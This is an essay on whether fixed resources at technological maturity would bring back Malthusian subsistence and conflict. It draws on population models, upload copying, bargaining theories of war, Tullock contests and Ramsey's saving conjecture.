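Suppose R is 100, A is 2, s is 1 and a is 1/2. The population settles at 400, and output per head is 1. If an invention then doubles A, output per head jumps to 2. Parents can afford more children, and the population grows until it has quadrupled to 1,600 and output per head is back at 1. Doubling R instead would double the population, again with no lasting gain in income.

How long a rise in income lasts depends on how strongly births respond to it. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use a version of the model in which each child has one parent and parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children. (They put technology inside the power, so doubling it only doubles the population.) With their rule for births, income in the example falls from 2 to 1.41 after one generation, 1.19 after two and 1.04 after four. If a generation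 is thirty years, more than 95 per cent of the gain disappears within 120 years.

Under their rule, the subsistence income also depends on how much of their income parents choose to spend on children. Suppose a child costs half a unit to raise. Parents who spend half their income on children then replace themselves at an income of 1, and parents who spend a quarter replace themselves at an income of 2. A country of only the second kind would settle at 100 people, each with an income of 2, much like Mill's comfortable stationary state. But if a few parents of the first kind arrive, they have two children each, so their numbers double every generation. As the population grows, income falls towards 1. At that income the more restrained parents have only half a child each and gradually disappear, so the comfortable state lasts only while nearly everyone is equally restrained.

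Subsistence in this sense need not mean hunger, but the fall to that level can be harsh. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled farmers who settle a new habitat. The settlers have surplus food, which may last a long time, until shortages quickly raise deaths and lower births. Living conditions then stay poor indefinitely. A larger habitat prolongs the surplus, but a population that doubles every 70 years would fill twice the space only 70 years later.

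### The world before 1500

Ashraf and Galor tested Malthus's theory on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. If the theory was right, places with better land or technology should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes.

They rated land by how much of it was arable and how well its soil and temperature suited farming. Technology was harder to measure, and large populations may themselves speed up invention, so they used a proxy: the number of years since most people in a country's present territory had taken up farming. Early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. They then compared population density and income across countries, allowing for continent, latitude and access to coasts and rivers.

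Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1 per cent longer farming history was associated with 1.09 per cent higher population density, and 1 per cent more productive land with 0.58 per cent higher density. Income estimates exist for only 31 of these countries. Among those, a 1 per cent longer farming history was associated with 1.34 per cent higher density and 0.16 per cent higher income, and 1 per cent more productive land with 0.58 per cent higher density and 0.04 per cent higher income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

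Some hidden quality might have made certain peoples both early farmers and numerous. To check this, Ashraf and Galor counted the wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that had lived in each region before farming. The number of these species would have affected when farming began, but was unlikely to affect population thousands of years later in any other way. In the 96 countries with such data, the estimated increase in population density from a 1 per cent longer farming history rose to 2.08 per cent. There were too few income figures to repeat the check for income.

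The evidence that technology left income unchanged is therefore weaker than the evidence that it raised population. Within the usual margin of error, a farming history 1 per cent longer could have raised income in 1500 by as much as 0.4 per cent. The estimate for land is more precise. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and they would be weak evidence if he had filled gaps by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison suggested that he had not, and Ashraf and Galor report that their results held up in checks designed for this problem.

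In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the historical condition approximately Malthusian, but people did not always live at subsistence level. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* notes that climate, migration, disease and war often kept early populations far from the Malthusian balance. A civilization that could prevent most disasters would have fewer such interruptions, so it might stay closer to subsistence than medieval farmers did.

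### Abundance as a brief interval

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson (2009) argues that the present is an exception, and that people have become richer only because income has grown faster than population. Like Karnofsky, he holds that the galaxy has too few atoms for such growth to continue, and he expects population to catch up if people remain free to have as many children as they like. Most of our distant descendants would then live near subsistence, although he thinks they would be basically happy.

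The title refers to an age in Aboriginal Australian belief whose events set the values and laws of society. Hanson thinks future generations will remember our age as a time when wealth protected people from their mistakes. A rich person can hold false beliefs, or values that do nothing for survival, and still live long and comfortably. Such mistakes would do much more harm to people living near subsistence, so he expects behaviour to become well adapted again. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had not thought much about how hard and painful that return might be.

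Bostrom expects the same pressure and asks which activities would survive it. People today do not try to maximize their number of descendants. A man who did would donate to as many sperm banks as he could. If society stayed as it is for long enough, this would change, and Bostrom concludes that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". Competition for a bare living could then eliminate any activity that did not help to earn one.

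In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people become uploads (emulations of human brains). They hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then to do their writing, and finally to make decisions about their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they lose out to the rest. The result might be a rich economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that there is no good reason to assume that evolution will prevent them.

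Art and play might survive because they help those who engage in them. A peacock's tail attracts mates because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and a talent for music may also advertise ability. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough to preserve art and play. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities using far fewer resources. And a display that did survive might have no value of its own, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America publicly destroyed their wealth to compete for prestige. Play might also make workers more productive, but competition would preserve only as much of it as increased their net output.

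The argument that fixed resources lead to universal poverty assumes that output has a ceiling, the wish to reproduce is heritable, copying takes few resources, and nobody limits copying.

### A ceiling on output

In the model, income per head can stay constant while population grows if technology keeps improving. If a is 1/2, an improvement of 1 per cent a year offsets population growth of about 2 per cent. In a steady state at technological maturity, A and R have stopped growing, so any population growth lowers income per head. Population growth of only 0.1 per cent a year would halve it about every 1,400 years.

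Endless creativity would not remove this limit, because a child still needs food and an upload still needs energy. If songs improved while energy per head fell, the population could keep growing until nobody had the resources to raise another child. Better songs could make life at subsistence more pleasant, which might partly support Hanson's view that people would be happy. The premise about output therefore seems sound, at least for the things that reproduction requires. But the premise limits only total output, and a small population could live comfortably on a fixed total as long as it stayed small.

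### Small families and large ones

Birth rates have fallen steeply in rich countries, which Bostrom says would have surprised Malthus. If people have fewer children as they grow richer, the result is the opposite of what Malthus's model predicts. A shrinking population leaves more resources for each person, and people then have even fewer children.

Hanson and Bostrom reply that this is true of the average family but not of every group. Women in the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have nine children on average. The sect has grown even though many of its members leave. If all nine children survive, it keeps growing as long as more than two of them stay and have equally large families. A group with smaller families could also come to outnumber everyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that averages three surviving children per woman, while everyone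 else averages two. If nobody leaves, the group will be as large as the rest of the population after about 23 generations, or 700 years.

There is some evidence that family size is heritable, whether through genes or upbringing. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, report that people from larger families in developed countries tend to have more children themselves. They also discuss the theory that a few well-educated children may eventually produce more descendants than a large family would. One study they cite tested this and found that men were not maximizing their number of grandchildren. Low birth rates therefore look more like a poor fit between old instincts and new conditions than a way of leaving more descendants.

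The reply assumes that groups keep their customs as they grow. A small sect can watch its members closely, but that might be impossible for a sect that included half the world, and its members might start to want smaller families. If so many people left that only two children per family stayed, the sect would stop growing. But birth rates would stay low indefinitely only if something like this happened to every prolific group that ever arose, and selection would favour the groups best at keeping their children. The argument is therefore a poor guide to the next few centuries, but it is hard to reject over millions of years unless something else limits births.

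### The price of a copy

A human couple can have about one child a year, and that child takes about 15 years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If it doubled every week, one upload could have more than four quadrillion copies after a year, provided there were enough computers to run them. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy was growing.

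Uploads could multiply until wages fell to subsistence even if none of them wanted offspring. Suppose a year of energy for one upload costs 0.9 and renting a computer to run it costs 0.1. If employers pay more than 1 for a year's work, anyone who is allowed to copy a worker can profit by doing so, and new copies will keep appearing until the wage falls to 1. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson similarly argued that factories could produce emulations so quickly that wages would fall to near subsistence. He added that the economy would also grow faster, because the slow production of humans now limits its growth. At the physical limits, however, the economy could no longer grow to absorb the new workers.

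If copying proves expensive or uploads prove impossible, wages would settle at a higher level or take much longer to fall. But even a slowly reproducing population has billions of years to fill any territory. Cheap copying therefore matters mainly because it leaves little time to respond, and because profit can drive population growth without a heritable wish for children.

### Limits on numbers

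Hanson's forecast applies unless there are "strong central controls". A commenter on the essay thought such controls were likely, because people in power would restrict reproduction wherever it caused them problems. Some regions would then be crowded and poor while others stayed comfortable.

Suppose two regions each have 100 units of resources and the same technology as before. One doesn't limit its population and fills up with 400 people, each with an income of 1. The other admits no more than 25 people, each with an income of 4. About 94 per cent of all people then live at subsistence, much as Hanson predicted, but the other 6 per cent own half of all resources.

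Bostrom doubts that a region like the second could last beside a rival unless a singleton governed both, because selection would favour whichever region produced more.

The model supports him less on population than one might expect. The crowded region produces 400 units and needs them all to keep its people at subsistence. The region of 25 people produces 100 and needs 25, so it could use the other 75 for defence. With 100 people it would produce 200 and have 100 left over, the largest surplus possible at any population size. A ruler who cared only about military strength might therefore limit births too. The crowded region would still have more soldiers, and it could cut everyone's rations during a short war. But a limit on births need not make a region weak. The greater danger may be that a region with hostile neighbours uses its surplus for weapons.

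Limits on reproduction would be harder to enforce among uploads. If a few families ignore a limit on human births, the authorities have decades to react. Illegal copies that doubled in number every week could outnumber the legal population within months, if they had enough hardware. The authorities would have to control computers and energy as well as reproduction.

### Which tastes survive

In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled natural selection among agents with different preferences, in an economy whose population depends on its resources. They predict that if nobody limits reproduction, the economy will reach an equilibrium in which the population is as large as the environment can sustain and every agent has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness its resources allow. The surviving agents also follow the "golden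 rule" of saving.

Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that this rate of saving gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. Saving too little leaves descendants with few tools, and saving too much leaves them little to consume after maintaining their tools. Suppose output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker, and a fixed share of capital wears out every year. A lineage that saves a third of its income can consume about 35 per cent more in the long run than one that saves a tenth, and about 24 per cent more than one that saves six-tenths. It can use the extra consumption to support more descendants.

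Such agents would be extremely patient on behalf of their descendants. Hansson and Stuart find that they act as if a future generation's welfare counted as much as their own. Collins adds that the discount rate in their model, the rate at which people value future benefits less than present ones, would match long-run population growth. It would therefore be zero once the population stopped growing. Selection would then remove impatience along with other tastes it does not favor.

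People in developed Western countries save much less than the golden rule implies, though Asian countries come closer. Human tastes may still be adapting to modern conditions, or Hansson and Stuart's model may leave out something important, such as disasters that strike a whole population at once. Collins and colleagues also point out that the model assumes consumption serves fitness without stating how agents divide their resources between consumption and reproduction. Other models they review give different results. In one, the long-run interest rate is about 2 per cent a year, while in another, evolution does not determine any particular degree of patience. The broad prediction that selection favours whatever increases fitness therefore seems more secure than the prediction of perfect patience.

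Parents who want the most children are not always the fittest. In *Economic growth and evolution*, Collins describes a model by Oded Galor and Omer Moav in which some people inherit a preference for well-educated children and others for many children. In the model, the Malthusian struggle favoured traits that helped growth, and this helped set off the Industrial Revolution. In the modern period, the preference for education reduces fitness because parents spend too much on each child. At technological maturity, education could still be worthwhile if it made workers more productive, but perhaps not if every useful skill could be copied.

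### Wages and rents

So far, everyone in the model has lived on an equal share of output. If some people own the resources and others only work, workers can live at subsistence while owners live above it. Competing employers pay a worker about what one more worker would add to output, which economists call labour's marginal product. In the model this equals (1 − a)y, so if a is 1/2, workers receive half of output and owners receive the other half as rent.

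With the original numbers and a subsistence wage of 1, there are now 100 workers rather than 400. They produce 200 units, of which 100 go to wages and 100 to rent. If ten owners share the rent equally, each has ten times the subsistence income. Doubling technology then raises the number of workers to 400 and total rent to 400. Each worker still earns 1, but each owner's income has risen from 10 to 40.

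Leaving aside the few owners, average output per head is 2 both before and after the invention. The average could therefore stay the same while most people's incomes stagnated and a small group became four times richer. Ashraf and Galor's finding about average income is compatible with this, because their model treats income as output per worker and their data do not show who received it. Ruling elites in early states are likely examples of such a group. *Multiple steady statehood* (Lagerlöf, 2021) describes the theory that farming made these states possible by producing a food surplus that could support a ruling elite.

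The amount of rent at technological maturity is uncertain. If a were one-tenth, owners would receive only a tenth of output. Their comfort also depends on how they pass on their property. If each generation divides it equally between two children, a rental income of 10 falls to 1.25 per descendant after three generations. If one child inherits everything, that child still receives 10, and any other children must live on wages. In a population that has stopped growing, an owner with a single heir leaves as many successors as a worker does, so selection on numbers does not work against the owner. A family with many heirs spreads through the workforce but gains no land by doing so.

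A type can therefore gain in numbers without gaining resources. Suppose a new kind of worker can replace itself on a wage of 0.8 and displaces all the others. The number of workers rises from 100 to about 156, and output rises from 200 to 250. The new workers make up nearly the whole population but own nothing, and the total rent going to the owners rises from 100 to 125.

Bostrom's fear that competition would strip out music and leisure then applies much more strongly to workers than to owners. An owner who spends all its rent on music can do so again the next year. Bostrom accepts that strict property rights might limit the loss to resources that such owners did not already have. He adds that if many owners want conscious, playful minds to exist in the far future, each may leave the others to fund them. This problem affects anyone who wants such minds to exist elsewhere, but an owner who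 enjoys its own music has no reason to wait for others to fund it. All of this assumes that property rights hold, but a hundred workers living at subsistence would have much to gain by seizing the property of ten owners.

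## Whether fixed resources turn rivalry into conflict

In the last example, a hundred workers lived on half of an economy's 200 units of output and ten owners took the other half. Dividing that output is zero-sum, but fighting over it is negative-sum because a fight destroys part of the total. Suppose an uprising was certain to succeed but would permanently cut output by a fifth. The workers would end up with 160 units and the owners with nothing. If the owners instead agreed to let the workers have 165 of the original 200 units, they would keep 35, and both sides would be better off than after an uprising.

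In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two rivals, A and B, who want the same prize. A would win it in a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A can therefore expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. If A would win with 60 per cent probability and war costs each side 10 per cent of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so such a split exists whenever war costs either side anything.

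This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided in any proportion. Matter and energy are easy to divide, unlike a throne. In *Economics of Conflict*, Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas list further reasons rivals may settle: dislike of risk and the gains from combining what each side has.

A very long plateau weakens the argument, because the losses from war matter only relative to what is at stake. If a war cut each side's output by a tenth for a thousand years, each would lose one ten-billionth of what it could produce over a trillion years. For agents that care about the distant future as much as the present, the range of acceptable splits would be extremely narrow, and a small obstacle could stop them from finding one. Permanent losses, such as burned fuel or dead people, don't shrink relative to the stakes as the plateau gets longer.

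### Hidden strength and promises nobody can enforce

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational rivals might fight even though a better bargain exists. One is that each side has private information about its strength and plans. Suppose two sides contest $100 and war costs each of them $20. If both know that they are equally matched, each expects $30 from war, so they can easily agree on a split. But if each is sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They can't easily fix this by sharing information, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and an honest account might reveal its plans.

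Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew what its recent army reforms had achieved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had boasted of its strength, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, that would have helped them defeat it.

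Technological maturity should reduce this problem, because nobody could have a secret invention. Rivals could still hide their stockpiles and their determination, and an owner would see a neighbour 100 light years away as it was a century earlier. Assadi hopes that cryptography might let a rival prove one fact about its forces without revealing others, or that reliable lie detectors might show how determined its leaders are. But deception could improve as well. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software for checking that a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real weapon.

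The other reason is that rivals may be unable to bind themselves to a promise. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and threatening to retaliate doesn't help because a dead victim can't carry out the threat.

How serious this is depends on the advantage of attacking first. In the example where A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and costs are 10 per cent, that chance may depend on who attacks first. A peaceful split then lasts only if neither side would gain by a surprise attack.

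| | A's chance if A attacks | A's chance if B attacks | A's share in splits that both would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender has the advantage | 50% | 70% | 40 to 80% |
| No advantage | 60% | 60% | 50 to 70% |
| Attacker has a small advantage | 65% | 55% | 55 to 65% |
| Attacker has a large advantage | 75% | 45% | None |

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage large enough to rule out every peaceful split has often caused a war. Even European leaders in July 1914, who saw great advantage in striking first, did not reason that it made a peaceful split impossible. He thinks it more plausible that a smaller advantage narrows the range of splits both sides would accept and makes every other obstacle to agreement harder to overcome.

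Assadi points out that a country with a 60 per cent chance of winning might accept 60 per cent of the disputed resources and then, having grown stronger, ask for more. This further difficulty would be worse at the physical limits than it is today. In a full galaxy, the disputed resources would be matter and energy, which agents also use to fight, so almost any concession would make the next demand more dangerous.

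Suppose A and B hold half each, and A's odds of winning a war are always 1.5 times the ratio of its holdings to B's. If each side loses 1 per cent of the total by fighting, A can expect 59 per cent from a war, so it can demand that much. With 59 per cent it can demand 67, and further demands bring it to 75, 80, 85 and 89 per cent. B can foresee these demands and can expect 39 per cent if it fights at the start, so it fights. If each side would lose 10 per cent instead, A can expect only the half it already has, and B need not give up anything. Existing holdings are therefore safer when both sides would lose more by fighting.

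Assadi describes possible ways to make promises binding. Countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit by breaking a treaty, or build robots together to enforce it. The deposit has to be worth more than a country would gain by cheating, and it has to be held by someone neither side can rob.

### What rivals waste without fighting

Even rivals that never fight can use up much of what they are competing for. Economists often study this with a model that takes its name from Gordon Tullock. In a standard Tullock contest, n rivals spend resources on winning a prize worth 1, and each receives a share in proportion to its spending. If one rival spends x and the others spend Y between them, it ends up with

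x/(x + Y) − x.

A rival gains by spending more as long as Y/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. If n rivals are alike, each stops at (n − 1)/n² of the prize, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. That is half the prize with two rivals and 90 per cent with ten, as in the race for Galaxy 2. Each of the ten spends 9 per cent of the prize to win 10 per cent.

That race ended once every system had been claimed. A contest over a resource that arrives every year, such as starlight, could be repeated for as long as the stars shine.

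These are the amounts that rivals would choose if each wanted as much as possible for itself. Selection can push spending higher because it acts on relative shares. Suppose two rivals each spend 0.25 and keep 0.25. If one raises its spending to 0.3, it keeps slightly less, about 0.245, but its share grows because its rival keeps only about 0.205. If whoever is ahead gradually replaces whoever is behind, spending will keep rising until each side spends 0.5 and nothing is left. An agent that only wants to be rich has no reason to spend this much, but one that cares about being ahead does, and one that fears what a stronger neighbour would do might too.

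Rivalry between states could also harm their own citizens. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes two speakers who took opposite sides on this at a workshop in July 2025. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce the protections they give their citizens, as it has in the past. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when successful ones become more common. He argued that some conditions, such as having only two competing states, allow stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare.

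The claims are compatible, since MacInnes said "sometimes" and Patell "under certain conditions". The Tullock contest gives one possible reason the number of states could matter. If states divide everything they produce through such a contest, two states leave half of it for their citizens and ten leave a tenth. But having only two states does not guarantee that citizens keep anything, because selection on relative standing can drive even two rivals to spend everything. Much would depend on whether a state's citizens make it stronger. A government that needs healthy workers and loyal soldiers has a military reason to look after them, and it loses that reason if machines do the work and the fighting.

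### When an armed peace lasts

The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked when rivalry can last without a ruler. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy, as distinct from chaos, as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Examples in a later version, a 2009 chapter with the same title, include the miners and claim jumpers of the California gold rush and male elephant seals fighting over females. Each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or gain more.

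He found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

The lower the returns to fighting effort, the less a lead in strength helps. Suppose A starts with twice as much as B, both always spend the same fraction of their holdings on fighting, and each contest divides everything in the ratio of their efforts raised to a power m, which measures the returns. If m is 1/2, A's lead shrinks from 2:1 to about 1.4:1, then 1.2:1, and the two end up nearly equal. If m is 2, the lead grows to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1, and B soon has almost nothing.

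People with ten times the subsistence income can spend a third of it on weapons and still live well. A population at subsistence cannot spend anything on weapons without shrinking. If crowding brought back Malthusian poverty, it could therefore end an armed peace that had lasted while everyone was rich.

When anarchy fails, Hirshleifer expects it to turn into either a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or "amorphy", a formless state. A hierarchy that covered everyone would be a singleton.

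### What the end of growth changes

Ending growth removes one peaceful way to get richer. In an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year, an investment in new machinery doubles in about 14 years, so conquest has to offer a higher return to be worthwhile. At the physical limits, new machinery can only replace old machinery. An owner that still wants more has to get it from somebody else, and weapons may become the best use of its surplus.

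But growth also causes wars, because rivals grow at different speeds. A country that expects a neighbour to overtake it may attack while it still can. The neighbour would gladly promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise. Fearon treats this as another failure of commitment and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

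Assadi writes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95. The 95 per cent figure seems too high. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise from 15 per cent would give a country roughly three-quarters of world output. That share would probably still be enough to dominate the rest.

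At technological maturity, nobody could pull ahead by having an industrial revolution first, but some shifts in power would remain. An owner of Sun-like stars, for example, would know that they will burn out billions of years before its neighbour's small red ones. A slow shift is much less dangerous than a sudden one, because the two sides can adjust their bargain gradually and neither has to trust the other with much at once. Alliances could still change quickly, and with many owners, these changes may be the main remaining source of sudden shifts.

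Rarer shifts in power therefore give every agent less reason to fight, including those that want only to keep what they have and would fight out of fear. The loss of peaceful growth matters only to agents that want more.

### Agents that have enough

Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Assadi cites Drexler, who used this in 2018 to argue for cooperation, and quotes a 2023 paper by Ben Garfinkel on what it means for conflict. Prosperity gives a robber more to steal, but it also makes people more content with what they have. Garfinkel argues that people become satisfied quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

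Suppose an owner's satisfaction equals the logarithm of its income, measured in multiples of subsistence. Two owners with equal incomes can live in peace or fight a war that destroys nothing, in which the winner takes everything except the loser's subsistence. If each starts with twice the subsistence income, an owner should fight only if its chance of winning is above 63 per cent. The threshold rises as the owners get richer, to 85 per cent at 50 times subsistence and 92 per cent at 5,000 times.

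The total at the plateau is fixed, so this protection depends on how many agents share that total. Population growth would remove most of the protection if it pushed incomes back towards subsistence.

If war destroyed nothing, an owner whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its income would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50 per cent, however rich it already was. This is true of expansion-only agents and of some altruists. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible values the thousandth star as much as the first, because it supports just as many people. Unlike an expansion-only agent, such an altruist has a good reason to avoid the destruction war causes. Assadi also warns that diminishing satisfaction from extra income is a fact about present-day human psychology and may not hold for later minds.

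A few insatiable agents can force the rest to arm themselves. *War or peace?* (2006) follows Thomas Hobbes in expecting a mixed population of moderates, who prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome, and dominators, who don't. It criticises earlier analyses for giving everyone the same preferences. If one neighbour in ten is a dominator and a resource owner can't tell which, the owner has to prepare to defend itself against all ten, and they may not know whether its weapons are for defence or attack.

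Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that diminishing returns make cooperation an evolutionary advantage. He imagines two pairs of equally good foragers. On the first day, a sharer in one pair and a non-sharer in the other find far more food than they can use, while their companions find nothing. The sharer gives away food that would have done her little good and saves her companion's life. When their luck reverses, he saves hers. The non-sharer lets his companion starve and later starves too. Vallstrom expects wealthy old civilizations to be cooperative for similar reasons and to see no point in settling whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

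The experiments Vallstrom cites had mixed results. In one common experiment, a player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which Vallstrom counts as cooperation. But proposers tend to offer a smaller share of larger sums, and in some studies people became more willing to lie as the reward grew.

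The step from foragers to galaxies is harder to accept. Foragers benefited from sharing because their luck varied from day to day, but a star's light hardly varies. More importantly, the benefit that levels off is well-being, while selection depends on survival, numbers and resources. A civilization content with one star may be happy and peaceful, but it leaves the other stars to any civilization that wants more. Vallstrom correctly notes that very fast reproduction can be a disadvantage, but slow expansion would also fill a galaxy in time. His argument better explains why civilizations might get along in a full galaxy than why none would fill it.

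### A stock that anyone can drain

Satiation helps less when several agents draw on the same stock of free energy, such as a gas cloud that none of them can keep the others from using. Each knows that the others will take part of whatever it leaves.

Suppose a slightly impatient sole owner would use one-millionth of the remaining stock each year. Half would be left after 693,000 years. Now suppose ten such agents share the stock, and each agent's satisfaction is the logarithm of what it uses. If each makes its best choice given what the others take, each uses almost a millionth of the remaining stock a year, and half is gone after about 69,000 years. The agents have the same preferences as the sole owner, but each has less reason to save because it would get back only about a tenth of what it saved.

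If agents can also pump energy out and store it privately, they have a reason to empty the common stock as fast as their machines allow, and they compete to own the most pumps. Agents that hoped to wait for a colder universe would have to take their share first and guard it while they waited. Hirshleifer's work suggests that where resources are consumed on the move and nobody can hold territory, the result is a scramble, and anarchy in his sense does not develop.

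The obvious remedy is to divide the stock early, and people sometimes manage this without a government to force them. Assadi retells Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s agreed to limit the number of licences and mapped out fishing spots far enough apart not to interfere with one another. They drew lots for the spots and moved one place along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They also policed the system themselves, which was probably easier in one harbour, where a cheat would be occupying someone else's spot, than among agents spread over many light years.

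### Three ways to stop competition from steering the future

Assadi gives three conditions for keeping competition from deciding how the world develops: a world government, coordination among independent powers, and a strong defensive advantage. A world government or a treaty could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to results nobody wants, much as countries agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

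No world government has ever existed, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a small part of the future. An order sent across the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years to arrive, so a government of that size would have to rely on officials, or copies of itself, that behaved predictably without instructions. Agreements between independent powers face the obstacles Fearon identified, and they cannot satisfy agents that want nothing except expansion.

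Assadi estimates a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each of the three conditions will be absent, given that the earlier ones are absent. Someone who thinks each chance is even gets 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to think each condition nearly 80 per cent likely even when the earlier ones are absent. The calculation is a useful check on overconfidence, but it gives a true lower limit only if competition is certain to steer the future when all three conditions are absent. It might not do so if the competitors wanted the same things, or if their successors did not resemble them.

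### How far distance protects

Assadi cites the Andaman Islanders as a precedent for safety through defence. Farmers displaced foragers elsewhere but could not reach remote islands until ships improved, and some Andamanese still live as foragers. Space may offer much better isolation. Once groups of galaxies lose contact, more than 100 billion years from now, each will be perfectly safe from the others.

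Within a group, distance only partly protects a defender. An invading fleet has to carry its weapons and fuel for many light years, while the defender can use the whole output of a star. The attacker also has to plan with old information and cannot easily send reinforcements.

Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence has the advantage in space, but he is not. He worries that if they are wrong, there could be arms races with agents that care only about expansion and would not want to stop building weapons.

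Physics gives at least one reason to take his doubt seriously. A one-tonne projectile moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 130,000 one-megaton bombs, and it arrives very soon after the light that would warn of its approach. Hitting a planet this way would destroy it rather than capture it, so an attacker that wanted a working economy would gain little. But the matter would still be there for whoever arrived next, so an attacker that wanted only raw materials might not mind. Defenders could scatter their machines among millions of small, moving habitats, though this would be somewhat less convenient and efficient.

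Even successful defence therefore uses up resources. Suppose an attacker must spend ten times as much as a defender to win. If an owner has one neighbour of its own size, and that neighbour could spare 90 per cent of its income for an attack, the owner must spend 9 per cent of its own income to be safe. If ten such neighbours might attack together, it must spend 90 per cent. A small owner among many can safely ignore its neighbours only if the advantage of defence is far greater than ten to one.

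Defense is a selection pressure because it takes a larger share of some owners' resources than of others'. The volume of a region grows with the cube of its radius, but its border grows only with the square. If guarding the border takes a tenth of a small region's resources, a region with 1,000 times the volume needs only a hundredth. Small owners would have good reason to merge, which might mean giving up the separate ways of life they were defending. How much defense an owner needs also depends on its values. A civilization of fragile people must protect every habitat, while one made of programs with backup copies can survive losing a few.

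Assadi adds that a strong defence may bring safety only to owners that first give up present consumption for the far future. The others would be gone before the safe period began. For those that remained, a defence that used few resources would leave more for other uses. Whether it also increased an owner's share of the total would depend on what the owner did with the resources it saved, and on whether anyone had anything to sell.

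## Selection among owners who neither multiply nor fight

Trade alone can shift resources from one kind of owner to another, even in the case most favourable to the claim that selection ends. In that case, the galaxy is full and nobody can take another owner's property by force. The owners live for ever and have no children, and their stars shine at a constant rate. Nobody can gain by breeding, fighting or arriving first, but the owners can still trade.

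Suppose two owners have stars that each yield 1 unit of energy per period. The owners differ only in patience, which economists measure by a discount factor. This is the weight a person gives to satisfaction one period from now compared with the same satisfaction today. The patient owner's factor is 0.99 and the impatient owner's is 0.98. Each owner's satisfaction is the logarithm of their consumption.

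Without trade, each owner would consume 1 unit per period forever. Both prefer a deal in which the impatient owner borrows from the patient one and repays the loan with interest out of its later starlight. At first, the impatient owner consumes 1.33 units and the patient one 0.67. After about 68 periods they consume equal amounts. After 1,000 periods the patient owner consumes nearly 2 units and the impatient one about 0.00016. Nobody cheated or forced the impatient owner, and at the start it had good reason to accept.

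### Ramsey's two classes

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a similar outcome at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". He imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. A family saves while the interest rate is above its own discount rate, and runs down its savings or borrows while the interest rate is below it. Wealth therefore stops changing only when the families that save have reached "bliss", an income so high that more would add nothing, and the others are down to the least they can live on.

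If bliss takes 10 units of income and bare survival takes 1, a society with 10 thrifty families and 90 improvident ones settles at an output of 190, of which the thrifty receive 100. The result is the same whichever families were rich at the start.

Ramsey described the settled state without showing that a society would reach it. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture for households that cannot borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that Becker's model has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household lives on its wages.

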